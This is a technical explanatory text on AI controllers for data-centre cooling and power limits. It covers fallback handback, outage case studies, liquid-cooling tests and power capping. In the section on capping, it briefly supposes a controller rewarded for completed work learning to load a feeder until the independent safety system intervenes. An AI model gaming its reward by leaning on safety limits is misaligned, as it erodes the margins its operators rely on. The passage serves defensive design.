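This example uses the 1 MW hall from the ride-through calculation. It takes 40 MJ to warm the hall by one degree. The AI controller runs in the cloud and sends an instruction every five minutes. The local controller takes back control from the AI after two missed instructions, or immediately if the warmest server intake reaches 25.5 °C.

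| Time | Event | Warmest intake |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The AI sets the chilled water to 47 °F and the fans to 60%; the link then fails | 24.4 °C |
| 14:05 | No instruction arrives, and the local controller keeps the last settings | 24.4 °C |
| 14:06 | The servers' load rises, and cooling falls 100 kW short | 24.4 °C |
| 14:10 | A second instruction is missing; the rules take over, alert the operator, begin to speed up the fans and start a second chiller | 25.0 °C |
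| 14:13 | The fans reach 80%, and cooling matches the heat load | 25.2 °C |
| 14:15 | The second chiller delivers cold water, and cooling exceeds the heat load by 60 kW | 25.2 °C |
| 14:25 | The hall is slightly cooler than when the link failed | 24.3 °C |

The temperature rises 0.2 °C after the handback, well within the 1.0 °C allowance for overshoot. The operator can then check the link and return control to the AI once the link is stable, or continue with rule-based control.

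The number of missed instructions allowed before handback is a compromise. A limit of five would not be reached until 14:25, when the intake would be above 27 °C, although the temperature trigger would have acted earlier, at about 14:13. Handing back after one would have kept the hall cooler, but every dropped message would end AI control until someone restored it.

The handback also worked because a second chiller was free to start. If the AI had stopped that chiller at 13:50 to save energy, a required two-hour wait before restarting could have kept it off until 15:50. The site could allow an emergency exception if the manufacturer agrees. Otherwise, the software should stop a chiller only if the remaining ones could handle a sudden rise in load.

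### Changing the settings gradually

The fans in the example took three minutes to speed up because a sudden change can itself cause problems. Suppose the local controller lowered the water setpoint from 47 °F to 45 °F in one step. The running chiller would go to full power to reach the new setpoint. Under the rules, this might count as a shortage of capacity and start another chiller. Once the water reached 45 °F, both chillers would run at light load and the rules would stop one of them. If the servers' load then rose, the limit on restarts could leave the plant one chiller short.

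The fast control loops can make the problem worse. Many of them respond to a running total of past errors as well as to the latest reading. If a loop had no control of its valve while the AI was in charge, its total may have grown large, and it could push the valve fully open or shut as soon as it takes over.

Control engineers avoid these jumps with a bumpless transfer. The loops first adopt the equipment's current positions as their starting point, which clears the old totals. The local controller then moves each setpoint steadily from the AI's last value to the one the rules would choose:

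setpoint after t minutes = rules' value + (AI's last value − rules' value) × (1 − t/T)

If the length of the transfer, T, is 10 minutes, the water setpoint in the example would pass 46 °F after five minutes and reach 45 °F after ten. Gamble and Gao include a smooth transfer among their mechanisms but don't explain how Google's works.

A slow transfer has a price when the hall is already short of cooling. If the shortfall falls steadily to zero over the transfer, the extra warming is

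shortfall × T / (2 × C)

where C is the hall's heat capacity. A shortfall of 100 kW adds about 0.2 °C over three minutes but 0.75 °C over ten, which would use up most of the overshoot allowance. Changes that add cooling should therefore happen as fast as the equipment can safely manage, while changes that reduce it can take much longer. A liquid-cooled AI hall may have far less time than this one.

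Correcting a fault can cause new trouble if all the waiting work resumes at once. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes how an automated process wrongly blocked access to files that virtual machines need to start. Engineers tested the reversal in one region, then applied it region by region. As access returned, waiting jobs resumed together and overloaded another service. Extra capacity didn't fix this at first, so the engineers removed all the traffic and let it back in gradually. A cooling plant that restarts all its motors together can overload its electrical supply in much the same way.

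### When the fallback isn't ready

A handback only changes which software chooses the settings, so it can't help if the chillers won't start. Published reports of outages show how easily that can happen.

On 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical infrastructure 18 miles from a Microsoft data centre in Sydney, and the resulting voltage dip shut down chillers across the site. According to Microsoft's account, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels are data centers at risk of unnecessary outages*, some chillers restarted automatically, but staff had to go up to the roof to restart 13 by hand. They worked from one building to the next, and by the time they reached the last five chillers, the water in the loop was so warm that a self-protection mechanism stopped the machines from starting.

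Those five chillers served two halls, which needed at least four and had two more on standby. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, which covers Microsoft's preliminary review, reports that all five running chillers failed and only one of the standby units worked. The pumps had not received the run signal from the chillers.

Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) gives the early part of the timeline, and Data Center Dynamics gives the recovery:

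| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:41 | The voltage dips |
| 08:43 | Five chillers fail to restart |
| 10:30 | Monitoring of storage and databases raises alerts |
| 11:15 | Repeated restarts have failed to stabilise the five chillers |
| 11:34 | Staff begin shutting down the remaining servers in the two halls |
| 12:12 | The chillers are running again |
| 13:30 | Hall temperatures are back within their limits |
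| 15:10 | All the equipment has power again |

The chillers came back 38 minutes after the shutdown began, because the water could cool once the servers stopped heating it. Some services didn't fully recover until 3 September. Storage and database alerts came almost two hours after the voltage dip, so a site can't rely on its computing systems for early warning of a cooling failure.

The lockout is relevant to any AI that runs the water warmer to save energy, though the accounts don't mention an AI controller. Suppose the chillers in the earlier 1 MW hall, which has 50 cubic metres of water in its pipes, can't start when the water is above 68 °F (20 °C). Staff have about 45 minutes before the lockout if the water starts at 45 °F, but about 37 if it starts at 49 °F (9.4 °C). A team that needed 40 minutes to reach the last chiller would be too late if the water started at 49 °F, even though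 the servers might still be cool enough in both cases.

Microsoft's preliminary review found the night staffing insufficient, and the company temporarily raised the team from three to seven. The final review found that the original team would have been sufficient if it had restarted the chillers with the greatest heat load first. A Microsoft vice-president said the three were only the people available to reset chillers, and that others were on site.

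The argument about order is plausible. For example, suppose three groups of chillers lock out after 60, 40 and 20 minutes, and a team needs 15 minutes for each group. Working in that order, the team would finish the third group 25 minutes too late, but in the reverse order it would finish every group in time. Still, the final review's conclusion about staffing is a judgement made after the event by the company responsible, and more staff would have given the team more room for error in either order.

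People can also make a cooling failure worse. On 28 November 2025, an outage at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading on CME Group's markets for more than ten hours. CyrusOne says in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. This overloaded the cooling system. CME says the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and eventually led several chillers to fail.

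These statements come from two companies with an interest in who gets blamed, so they are weaker evidence than Microsoft's reviews. But they don't contradict each other, and the site never lost power. CME also had a backup site near New York and chose not to use it, because the information it had suggested a short outage. Operators tend to hope that the next repair will work. A site can guard against this by setting a deadline in advance, for example by starting to shut down servers if the hall is still warming ten minutes after a handback.

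The switch to a backup can also fail when the backup works. In February 2026, a transformer failed at a Microsoft data centre in its West US region. Microsoft reports that the generators started as designed, but a control system fault stopped the site from switching to them automatically. The batteries ran out within minutes, and it took about three and a half hours to bring the whole site onto generator power. A site that tests its rules and its AI separately could have the same weakness in the handback between them.

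Failures with a shared cause are a recurring problem. w.media's *‘Thermal Event’ at Microsoft Azure data center causes an outage* reports that a power sag took every cooling unit offline at an Azure site in West Europe. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* (2026) warns that spare chillers offer limited protection against faults in shared controls, pipes or power feeds. The AI and the rules share the local controller and everything below it, so handing control back to the rules does not protect against faults there.

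Data Center Frontier's review covers about a dozen outages and doesn't attribute any of them to an AI cooling controller. The closest case is an Amazon Web Services disruption in October 2025, to which internal automation contributed, but that automation was cloud software unrelated to cooling. This is only weak evidence that AI cooling is safe, because the review draws on press reports, few sites use such controllers, and operators don't always publish causes. For example, after overheating at Amazon's northern Virginia sites took the trading platform Coinbase offline, The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* reported that Amazon had not yet explained why the cooling couldn't keep up.

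### Keeping operators in practice

When fixed rules run a plant, its operators see every day how the rules respond to heat, load and failed equipment. Under AI control, they may see this only during a handback, when something has already gone wrong. The better the AI works, the fewer handbacks there are, so operators get less practice and new staff may never have seen the rules run the plant.

Drills can replace some of that experience. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, told Data Center Dynamics that a well-developed drill of a scripted emergency procedure might have helped Microsoft's team in Sydney, or shown that it needed more people. John Booth, a consultant, wants sites to test all their systems together under various external emergencies, including chiller failure and recovery.

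A site could begin with a planned handback on a mild day, with the whole team present. Later drills could disconnect the cloud link without warning, feed the AI a stuck sensor reading, or take place with only the night crew on site. Besides the overshoot, engineers should record how long the plant takes to settle and how long someone takes to reach the equipment. Drills that stop a chiller should start with temperatures well below their limits, because they can cause overheating.

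Drills need to be frequent to reach everyone. If a site has four shift crews and holds one drill a month, each crew practises only three times a year.

Running the plant under the rules on regular days would give more practice. The Trane trials alternated daily between the AI and the rules, so both the switch and the rules were used regularly, though mostly at planned times. A permanent schedule could use the rules much less often. If an AI controller saves 1,750 MWh a year, running the rules one day a week would lose about 250 MWh of that saving, but it would give the operator 52 tests of the fallback a year and a fresh baseline for measuring the AI's savings.

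Those days would also show whether the rules still suit the plant. When a site replaces a pump or adds a row of servers, the AI may adapt through retraining, but the rules stay the same until an engineer rewrites them. After two years of successful AI control, a site's fallback rules could be designed for equipment it no longer owns.

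## Liquid-cooled AI halls

The air-cooled halls in the earlier examples take about 40 seconds to warm by one degree when cooling stops, and their heat load changes fairly slowly. In newer AI halls, coolant runs through the servers to the chips. The heat load can double within seconds, and much less material is available to absorb the heat.

### From the chip to the facility water

Coolant flows through cold plates that sit directly on the processors and carries the processors' heat to a coolant distribution unit (CDU). A heat exchanger in the CDU passes the heat to a separate loop of facility water, which takes it to chillers or outdoor coolers.

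*Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), a post by the chip maker NVIDIA, describes the company's Rubin servers, which have no fans and accept coolant at up to 45 °C. The coolant leaves at about 55 °C, which is warm enough for outdoor air to cool it through dry coolers (large radiators), so the chillers can often stay off.

Suppose the coolant has to be at least 8 °C warmer than the outdoor air for the dry coolers to work alone. With a coolant setpoint of 40 °C, the chillers must start when the air is above 32 °C. Raising the setpoint to 43 °C raises that threshold to 35 °C. How much this reduces chiller use depends on the climate. NVIDIA suggests in its design documentation that a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year.

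### Why a temperature sensor responds too late

A training job spreads one calculation over thousands of processors, which start and stop together. Phaidra's *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) describes racks that go from 20% to 100% of their power almost instantly.

Most CDUs use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adjusts the cooling according to the temperature error, its running total and its rate of change. The controller cannot respond until the coolant has warmed, and Phaidra puts the resulting delay at three to five minutes.

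A simple model shows why that is too long. ASHRAE reports that AI racks have gone from about 120 kW to several hundred kilowatts. Take a 120 kW rack whose share of the coolant, about 200 litres, stores 0.8 MJ per degree. At 30% load, the coolant enters the rack 5 °C warmer than the facility water. If the pumps and valves stay as they are, this gap grows in proportion to the heat, so a jump to 70% load would eventually warm the coolant by 6.7 °C. After t seconds, the rise is

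rise = 6.7 × (1 − e^(−t/111))

The 111 seconds is the coolant's heat capacity multiplied by the gap per kilowatt of heat (800 kJ/K × 5 K / 36 kW).

| Delay before the cooling responds | Rise in coolant temperature |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.6 °C |
| 1 minute | 2.8 °C |
| 3 minutes | 5.3 °C |
| 5 minutes | 6.2 °C |

The model leaves out the time valves take to open and coolant takes to travel, so real rises could be larger. It also assumes the pumps keep running.

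An AI controller that sends instructions every five minutes, as in the Trane trials, would miss the whole event. Advisory mode doesn't work either, because nobody can review a recommendation in ten seconds. Software has to make each decision, within limits that people can approve in advance.

### The Phaidra tests

In March 2026, Phaidra announced results from work with NVIDIA, the cloud provider CoreWeave and the data-centre operator Applied Digital. Phaidra's press release (2026) summarises the four companies' joint white paper, *AI Agents for Liquid-Cooled AI Factories*. The controller described in the paper uses reinforcement learning and reads the power that each rack draws. Power jumps before the coolant warms, so the controller responds to the jump by sending the coolant distribution unit (CDU) a new setpoint.

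Phaidra reports that this cut the effective delay to under ten seconds and that, during sudden ramps, the coolant temperature overshot its setpoint by 75–80% less than with "optimally-tuned" PID control. The company proposes that operators use the steadier temperature to run warmer supply water, which would leave more of a site's power for computing.

The tests compared the two controllers on two live systems, an NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD cluster that was training language models and CoreWeave's GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 processors each. Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025) describes how the company trained the controller on a digital twin of a SuperPOD, then tested it on production GB200 systems with a ramp from 30% to 70% load. Human experts had tuned the conventional controller. The AI outperformed it with only its simulation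 training, and did better still after several hours of learning on the live system.

Phaidra does not state in the release how long the tests lasted, how many ramps they included or how many racks they used. The number of racks could vary widely, since NVIDIA builds SuperPODs from units of eight racks and scales them past 128 racks. An operator would need all three numbers to set a limit from these results.

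The published temperatures also vary. Phaidra's product page, *Liquid Cooling Agent*, describes spikes of 5–6 °C falling to about 1 °C, which roughly fits the release. The January 2026 post, written as an unnamed operator's log, describes spikes of 3–5 °C falling to less than 0.5 °C on a 100 MW cluster. It also gives the reduction as 80%, which would leave 0.6–1.0 °C. The sites may have differed, but these figures are too imprecise for setting a limit.

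All four companies would benefit from a good result. Phaidra sells the controller, and CoreWeave is extending it across its liquid-cooled sites. NVIDIA sells the servers and includes Phaidra in its reference design for AI halls, and Applied Digital is a partner in the project. Phaidra has raised $120 million in total, according to GeekWire. In August 2026, InfraPartners and Phaidra announced plans to build the controller into prefabricated data centres. The announcement shows commercial demand but adds no test results.

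Even so, the claimed improvement is physically plausible. In the simple model, cutting the delay from three minutes to ten seconds reduces the temperature rise by almost 90%. This also suggests that most of the benefit may come from the power signal and less from learning, since a fixed rule that increased cooling in proportion to rack power would respond early too. The release doesn't show how much better the AI is than such a rule, because it compares the AI only with PID control that responds after the temperature changes.

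The 75–80% reduction may refer to the average overshoot or to another measure, such as the maximum. If it refers to the average, some ramps overshot by more than that average, and a safe setpoint has to allow for the worst of them. By the 3/n rule, showing that fewer than one ramp in 1,000 exceeds a given overshoot takes about 3,000 ramps in which none does, or 300 days at ten ramps a day. A rise from 20% to 100% load also adds twice as much heat as the 30–70% test, so it could cause at least twice the overshoot.

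### Simulations of liquid cooling

Independent researchers have studied the cooling of the Frontier supercomputer, but only in simulation or by recalculating past operation. Their work supports the idea that liquid-cooled sites waste energy through caution, but provides little evidence about fast ramps.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* uses a steady-state model and readings taken ten minutes apart. A ramp that lasts a few seconds could begin and end between two readings. The model gives the temperature at which the coolant settles but omits the peak it reaches first, and that peak determines the margin.

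The simulated changes also start from water much colder than NVIDIA's 45 °C limit. Jadhav and Liu list a typical supply temperature of 18–25 °C in Frontier's records, and their replay raised it by at most 1.5 °C, which would still leave the water more than 18 °C below the limit. The replay is useful evidence about saving pump power at Frontier, but a poor guide to running a hall close to its limit.

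The simulated controllers that Naug and colleagues trained are closer to Phaidra's. They receive each server group's heat input and temperature, so they too can respond before the coolant warms. They set the coolant's temperature and flow, and divide the flow among the server groups in each cabinet. The valve openings must add up to one, so sending more coolant to one group leaves less for the others. A controller that reacted strongly to one hot group could overheat its neighbours.

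Naug and colleagues trained the controllers for the servers and the cooling towers separately, because training them together had worked poorly. The server controllers earn reward for lower temperatures and the tower controllers for lower power use, so in this simulation the server controllers have no direct incentive to run the coolant close to its upper limit. An operator who changed the reward to favour warm coolant would need to repeat the safety tests.

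### The margin lost on handback

Phaidra's proposal to raise the water temperature treats the AI's smaller overshoot as spare margin. The calculation is easy to follow with a limit of 45 °C and an overshoot of 5 °C under conventional control. (The 45 °C comes from Rubin servers, whereas the tests used the earlier Grace Blackwell generation, so a real site would need the limit for its own equipment.)

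The highest safe setpoint is the temperature limit minus the overshoot. Under conventional control, with a limit of 45 °C and an overshoot of 5 °C, it is 40 °C. Reducing the overshoot by 75%, to 1.25 °C, appears to allow a setpoint of 43.75 °C.

| Setpoint | Peak under AI control | Peak if control returns to PID during a ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 41.25 °C | 45 °C |
| 43.75 °C | 45 °C | 48.75 °C |

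If the AI fails as a ramp begins, the overshoot returns to 5 °C and the coolant reaches 48.75 °C. This exceeds the limit by 3.75 °C, the same amount by which the operator raised the setpoint, because the extra margin existed only while the AI was working.

This is close to the worst case. If the AI had already increased the cooling before it failed, the overshoot would probably be between 1.25 °C and 5 °C. It could exceed 5 °C if the PID loop started with a wrong running total, which a bumpless transfer avoids. Testing a handback during a ramp would do the most to show whether the higher setpoint is safe, but Phaidra reports no such test in the release or on its product page.

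Processors slow themselves down when they get too hot, so overheating is more likely to waste computing time than to damage them. But CoreWeave's *Liquid Cooling for AI Data Centers* points out that one underperforming processor can affect a job running on up to 100,000 of them. It also lists fewer heat-related hardware faults as a benefit of liquid cooling, and warmer coolant might reduce that benefit. *NVIDIA's Warm-Water Cooling Shift and Its Implications for AI Data Center Infrastructure*, by the cooling supplier ACT, likewise warns that warmer coolant reduces thermal margin and makes behaviour during sudden changes more important.

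The risk is not negligible even if the AI seldom fails. Suppose it fails once a month, jobs start ten times a day at random, and the coolant takes ten minutes to return to 40 °C after each failure. A ramp would follow about 7% of failures within those ten minutes, which is nearly one a year. The rate could be higher because failures and ramps can share a cause. A network fault might disconnect the AI and interrupt the jobs, which would then all restart together while the AI was still offline.

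### Protecting the hall when the AI fails

An operator can deal with the lost margin in several ways. The setpoints below use the same 45 °C limit and an assumed 2 °C overshoot for a power-based rule.

| Remedy | Highest setpoint | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the margin that PID control needs | 40 °C | A ramp larger than any in the tests |
| Cool the loop before handing back | 43.75 °C | A ramp that starts before the loop is cool |
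| Limit the workload after a failure | 43.75 °C | A limit that takes effect too late |
| Run a second copy of the AI | 43.75 °C | A fault that affects both copies |
| Use rack power in the fallback rules | 43 °C | Loss of the power readings |

Leaving the setpoint at 40 °C keeps the margin below the hall's temperature limit but gives up the energy saving from warmer water. Peak temperatures are still 3.75 °C lower under AI control than under PID control, so the processors are less likely to slow down. This setpoint is the right starting point for a new controller because the hall stays within its limit under either system.

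If engineers plan to switch the AI off for maintenance, they can first lower the setpoint to 40 °C, wait for the coolant to settle and then hand back control. If the AI fails suddenly, there is no time for this. In the model, cooling one rack's share of the coolant by 3.75 °C requires removing 3 MJ of heat, which takes two and a half minutes with 20 kW of spare cooling. It may take longer on a hot day, because the warmer setpoint may have allowed the chillers to stay off, and they need several minutes to start.

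**Limiting the workload.** PID control can keep pace if the processors ramp up slowly enough. In the model, a controller that runs three minutes behind would keep the overshoot to 1.25 °C if the load took 16 minutes to rise from 30% to 70%. The site needs this restriction only while the AI is unavailable, so it would lose little computing time over a year. The local controller could hold back new jobs as soon as the AI stops responding. Power capping, which forces servers to draw less power, could slow any ramp already under way.

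Some of the hardware for this exists. NVIDIA describes programmable ramp rates for its GB200 systems, developed to protect the electricity grid. It also sells power supplies that store energy to smooth a rack's demand, but these don't reduce the load on the coolant, because the processors still produce the same heat. NVIDIA is previewing software that passes signals such as seasonal cooling headroom to its power manager. A seasonal signal changes far too slowly to help with a failure during a ramp. NVIDIA also promises only a best-effort response to emergencies, so a site would need to test how quickly the limit takes effect.

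In some halls, cooling may already depend on limiting the workload. NVIDIA advises designers to size each rack's cooling for the highest power setting, but the shared facility water loop for a lower one. If every rack reached full power at once, the loop could be too small.

A second copy of the AI on separate hardware protects against a crash or a failed network card. But if both copies use the same model, they will make the same mistakes, and if they share power meters, one faulty meter can give both wrong readings.

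A simpler backup would add rack power to the fallback rules, so that the local controller increases cooling as soon as power rises. Engineers can check such a rule line by line, and it needs no connection to the cloud. Naug and colleagues also convert their trained controllers into decision trees, sets of branching rules that people can read. A tree could serve as a more sophisticated backup, although it might copy the original controller's mistakes.

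The power-based rule looks like the best basis for a higher setpoint. Engineers could measure its overshoot by switching off the AI during planned ramps, starting with coolant well below 40 °C and including a jump from 20% to 100% load. If the largest overshoot were 2 °C, the setpoint could rise to 43 °C, which keeps 3 °C of the 3.75 °C increase that the AI appeared to allow. If the power readings were lost, the hall would still have only ordinary PID control, so the local controller should then hold back new jobs until the coolant has returned to 40 °C.

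## Limits on power

A data hall can run a degree too warm for hours with little harm, but an overloaded circuit will trip its breaker after a time that depends on the size of the overload. Every server on that circuit then loses power at once unless batteries take over. An AI controller that schedules computing jobs or sets power caps has to prevent such trips. The site's contract with the grid may also limit its total draw and how fast that draw can change.

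### How long a breaker waits

Wu, Deng and colleagues, in *Dynamo*, report how long the breakers in Facebook's data centres tolerate an overload:

| Circuit | Overload | Time before the breaker may open |
|---|---|---|
| Panel for one row of racks (190 kW) | 10% | about 17 minutes |
| Panel for one row of racks | 40% | about 1 minute |
| Main switchboard (2.5 MW) | 5% | as little as 2 minutes |
| Main switchboard | 15% | about 1 minute |

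A main switchboard tolerates less overload than a rack does, but its load is also steadier, because thousands of servers rarely peak at the same time. In 99% of cases, power varied within a minute by no more than 32% in a rack and 3% at a main switchboard. Wu and colleagues concluded that a control system has at most two minutes to remove an overload, and they designed Facebook's to do it in about ten seconds.

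Google's engineers preferred not to use the breakers' tolerance at all. In *Thunderbolt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain that the tolerance varies with the breaker's design and the surrounding temperature, and that overloads shorten the equipment's life. The engineers' approach suits a learning system better, because if the AI may plan only up to the breaker's rating, the delay before the breaker trips remains available for correcting mistakes.

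A failure elsewhere can also lower the power limit without warning. *TAPAS* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which four UPS units share the load. If one fails, the other three can carry only 75% of the original capacity. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) says the load must be reduced within ten seconds.

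### More servers than the circuit can feed

Oversubscription means installing more equipment than a circuit could feed if all of it peaked together. At Facebook, a 2.5 MW main switchboard supplies up to four smaller boards rated at 1.25 MW each, so together they could draw twice what the main switchboard can deliver.

Suppose a feeder is rated at 1,000 kW, and each server normally draws 8.2 kW but can reach 9.5 kW. Without oversubscription, the feeder has room for 105 servers. An operator could add more in steps:

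| Permitted servers | Ordinary load | Load at a shared peak | Excess to shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 861 kW | 998 kW | None |
| 108 | 886 kW | 1,026 kW | 26 kW |
| 111 | 910 kW | 1,055 kW | 55 kW |
| 115 | 943 kW | 1,093 kW | 93 kW |

With 115 servers, the feeder is well within its rating on an ordinary day. When the servers' power use peaks together, the load is 9% over the rating, and the site must shed about 93 kW before the breaker opens. It would have at least 17 minutes to do so if the breaker behaved like the one on Facebook's row panels, but only one or two minutes if it behaved like the one on the main switchboard.

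Whether the site can shed 93 kW depends on what the servers are doing. If a third of them run work that must not be slowed, the other 77 have to drop from 9.5 kW to 8.3 kW each. Patel and colleagues found that slowing the graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models could cut their peak power by up to 20% for a performance loss of no more than 7%. GPUs use about 60% of a server's power, so taking 1.2 kW from each server's GPUs would cut their power by about 21%, roughly the most the site could remove with so little performance loss. If 92 of the 115 servers were exempt, the other 23 would have to drop to 5.5 kW each, and some of their jobs would probably have to stop.

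A change in the mix of jobs can therefore make 115 servers unsafe even if nobody changes the limit. The permitted number of servers should come with a maximum share of exempt work. Kumbhare, Azimi and colleagues (2020) report in *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* that predicting which workloads are critical doubled the oversubscription possible at Microsoft Azure. A wrong prediction either slows a critical job or leads the operator to count on savings that the site can't obtain.

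### Raising the count in steps

The operator could install all 115 servers but let the AI switch on only 105 at first. Each increase needs a live test of the power capping, as well as the evidence required for any loosening step. Google's engineers ran such a test by lowering the trigger to just below the power their cluster was already drawing. The capping system then responded as it would in an emergency, although the circuit was never overloaded.

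Rollback is slower than for a temperature limit. Switching off ten servers removes up to 95 kW, but their jobs first have to save their work or move elsewhere. The operator therefore has to lower the server count before an overload, and rely on power capping during one.

That capping system should be separate from the AI. An AI that plans every five minutes is far too slow to stop an overload that opens a breaker in one minute. A shared system would also repeat the AI's mistakes. If the AI underestimates the power of a new job by 10%, a system that relies on its forecast will miss the excess, but a separate one that reads the meter will detect it. The AI can request lower power, but it shouldn't be able to raise the trigger, delay the response or exempt more jobs.

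A controller rewarded for completed work might learn to rely even on a separate capping system, loading the feeder until capping starts because the system prevents the worst result. The operator can count how often capping starts and reduce the number of servers if it happens more than a few times a year. If the meter fails, a fixed cap of 8.6 kW on each server limits the total to 989 kW without any measurement.

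### Google's Thunderbolt

Thunderbolt is an older example of such a system, designed for clusters in which ordinary processors use most of the power. It reads a meter near the protected circuit once a second. When power reaches 98% of the limit, it cuts the processor time of background jobs, such as log processing, to 1% of what they were using. Jobs that answer users' requests are exempt. For a while afterwards, it makes gentler cuts, removing a quarter of the background jobs' processor time for every second that power stays above 96% of the limit.

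The 2% gap below the limit is based on measurements in which the power of a nearly full cluster rose by no more than 2% of the limit in five seconds. The system usually responds within one or two seconds, but Li and colleagues allowed for five. To avoid a surge afterwards, the machines return to full speed at random times over a period of up to 20 seconds.

Each machine's cap also expires within 20 seconds unless the controller renews it, so a lost message can't leave a machine slow indefinitely. But if the network failed during an overload, the machines it cut off would return to full power, possibly before the overload ended. Google runs four copies of the controller, which protects against a controller crash but not against a broken link to the machines. A site that heavily oversubscribes its power may prefer caps that stay in place until someone removes them.

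Meters and the network that connects them were available about 99.9% of the time, which leaves almost nine hours a year without readings. During these gaps, a backup system estimates the risk from recent power levels and the length of the gap. If the risk is high, it blocks 20–50% of the processor cores in every machine, which also affects the exempt jobs. In a test that blocked 20% of cores, the slowest 1% of storage reads took at least 86 milliseconds, up from at least 79.

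Thunderbolt let Google install 9–25% more capacity than the circuits could nominally feed. It activated five times in the first 130 days of 2020, three times because power was high and twice because meter readings were missing, and the clusters' users didn't notice. This is good evidence from live operation, although it comes from the team that built the system. Five successes alone would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, so Google's deliberate tests matter as much as the real events.

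### Power caps for language models

Li and colleagues warned that Thunderbolt might not work where accelerators such as GPUs use most of the power. Patel and colleagues, at Microsoft, measured production clusters of this kind. Some were training language models, and others were doing inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests:

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power, as a share of the power provided | 97% | 79% |
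| Largest rise within 2 seconds | 37.5% | 9% |

A training job's GPUs start and stop together, so their power use rises and falls together. In inference, a GPU draws the most power while it reads a request and less while it writes the answer, and different requests reach these phases at different times. An inference cluster therefore has about 21% of its power to spare, compared with about 3% for a training cluster. Thunderbolt's 2% gap would be too small for either, since even inference power can jump by 9% in two seconds. A server count that is safe for inference could be unsafe if the scheduler filled the row with a training job.

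POLCA, Microsoft's design for inference, starts slowing GPUs before a row reaches its power limit because its commands can take up to 40 seconds to work, four times the UPS deadline. At 80% of the limit, it slows the GPUs that run low-priority work. At 89%, it slows them further and, if that isn't enough, slightly slows the high-priority ones too. An emergency brake acts within five seconds, but it brings the GPUs almost to a halt.

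In simulation, POLCA let a row of 40 servers grow to 52. Patel and colleagues based the simulation on six weeks of power records from a production cluster, using the first week to choose the settings and the rest to test them. The second trigger is 11 percentage points below the limit, but the largest rise within 40 seconds in the production data was 11.8 points. If rises grew in proportion to the number of servers, 30% more servers would increase that to about 15 points. The brake is therefore essential to the design, and an operator should measure the rises again each time it adds servers.

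*Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (September 2026) reports that software can cap NVIDIA's B200 GPUs in far less than 40 seconds, which suggests that newer hardware may ease this problem. But most of the difference may come from the route the command takes. Patel and colleagues found that software inside the server could change the settings of older GPUs within milliseconds. The 40 seconds applies to the external route that a cloud company needs when a customer controls the server's software.

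The newer paper treats a power cap as a guaranteed maximum for each GPU, but Patel and colleagues saw power briefly exceed the cap while models processed their prompts. The newer paper caps only the GPUs that generate answers, where power is steadier, and covers a single server node. It leaves for later study how quickly power can be cut in an emergency, so it doesn't yet justify adding more servers.

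### Cutting load at the grid's request

A grid operator may ask a data centre to use less power for a few hours, for example on a hot evening when air conditioners are running. Emerald AI sells software that reduces power use by lowering GPU power caps, pausing jobs or giving them fewer GPUs. The company has published three trials with its partners.

Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, describe the first, in Phoenix in May 2025. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, describe the two that followed:

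| | Phoenix | London | Virginia and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 256 GPUs | 96 GPUs, 130 kW | 80 GPUs and 60 kW at each site |
| Reduction | 25% | 10–40% | A cap of 375 W on each Virginia GPU |
| Duration | 3 hours | 2–10 hours in the long tests | 3 hours |
| Fastest response | 15-minute ramp | 30% in 40 seconds | 15-minute ramp |
| Effect on jobs | All stayed within their agreed slowdown | Top-priority jobs kept nearly full speed | Answers in Virginia began about 30 ms later |

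In Phoenix, the team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs and reports that the software met every power and performance target. The performance targets were generous for many jobs. The team sorted the work into four classes, which allowed average slowdowns of 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours. A training job could run at half speed and still count as a success. The team chose the jobs to represent typical AI work and, before the tests began, measured how each responded to less power.

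The London trial was harder because the software had no advance knowledge of when jobs would start or finish, and some requests came without warning. National Grid and the Electric Power Research Institute sent 22 requests over five days, with more than 200 separate targets for power and ramp speed. The cluster met them all. The paper's introduction counts the targets as events, which makes the trial sound larger. The workload was still a selected mix of training, fine-tuning and batch inference, with no users waiting for answers.

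The third trial moved inference from Virginia to Illinois when the power available in Virginia fell. A benchmarking tool generated the requests, although Williams and colleagues describe them as live traffic. The Illinois cluster's power rose by only 3.1 kW, about 5% of its size. It also had spare GPUs to start, which may not be true when a whole region is busy.

All three trials were much smaller than the sites they are meant to represent. A 100 MW site is about 770 times the size of the London cluster, and would have to shed 30 MW in 40 seconds to match the cluster's emergency response. Larger sites have more jobs to choose from, which helps, but each command also has to reach more equipment. The trials are good evidence that software can reduce the load of a cluster with flexible work, but little evidence that it can do so at a site full of customers who have paid for full speed.

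Measuring the cluster alone also overstates the percentage cut in the site's power use. The site in the earlier PUE example used 10 MW for computing and 2.5 MW for overheads. If the overheads stay the same, a 25% cut in the computing load reduces the site's draw by only 20%. To cut the site's draw by 25%, the software would have to cut the computing load by about 31%.

### What the grid asks for

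Planners have usually treated a data centre as a firm load, which has a right to full power at all times. Under the alternative, a non-firm connection, the site may connect sooner but must cut its use when the grid is under stress. Williams and colleagues note that a December 2025 order by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission led some grid operators to revise their terms for non-firm service.

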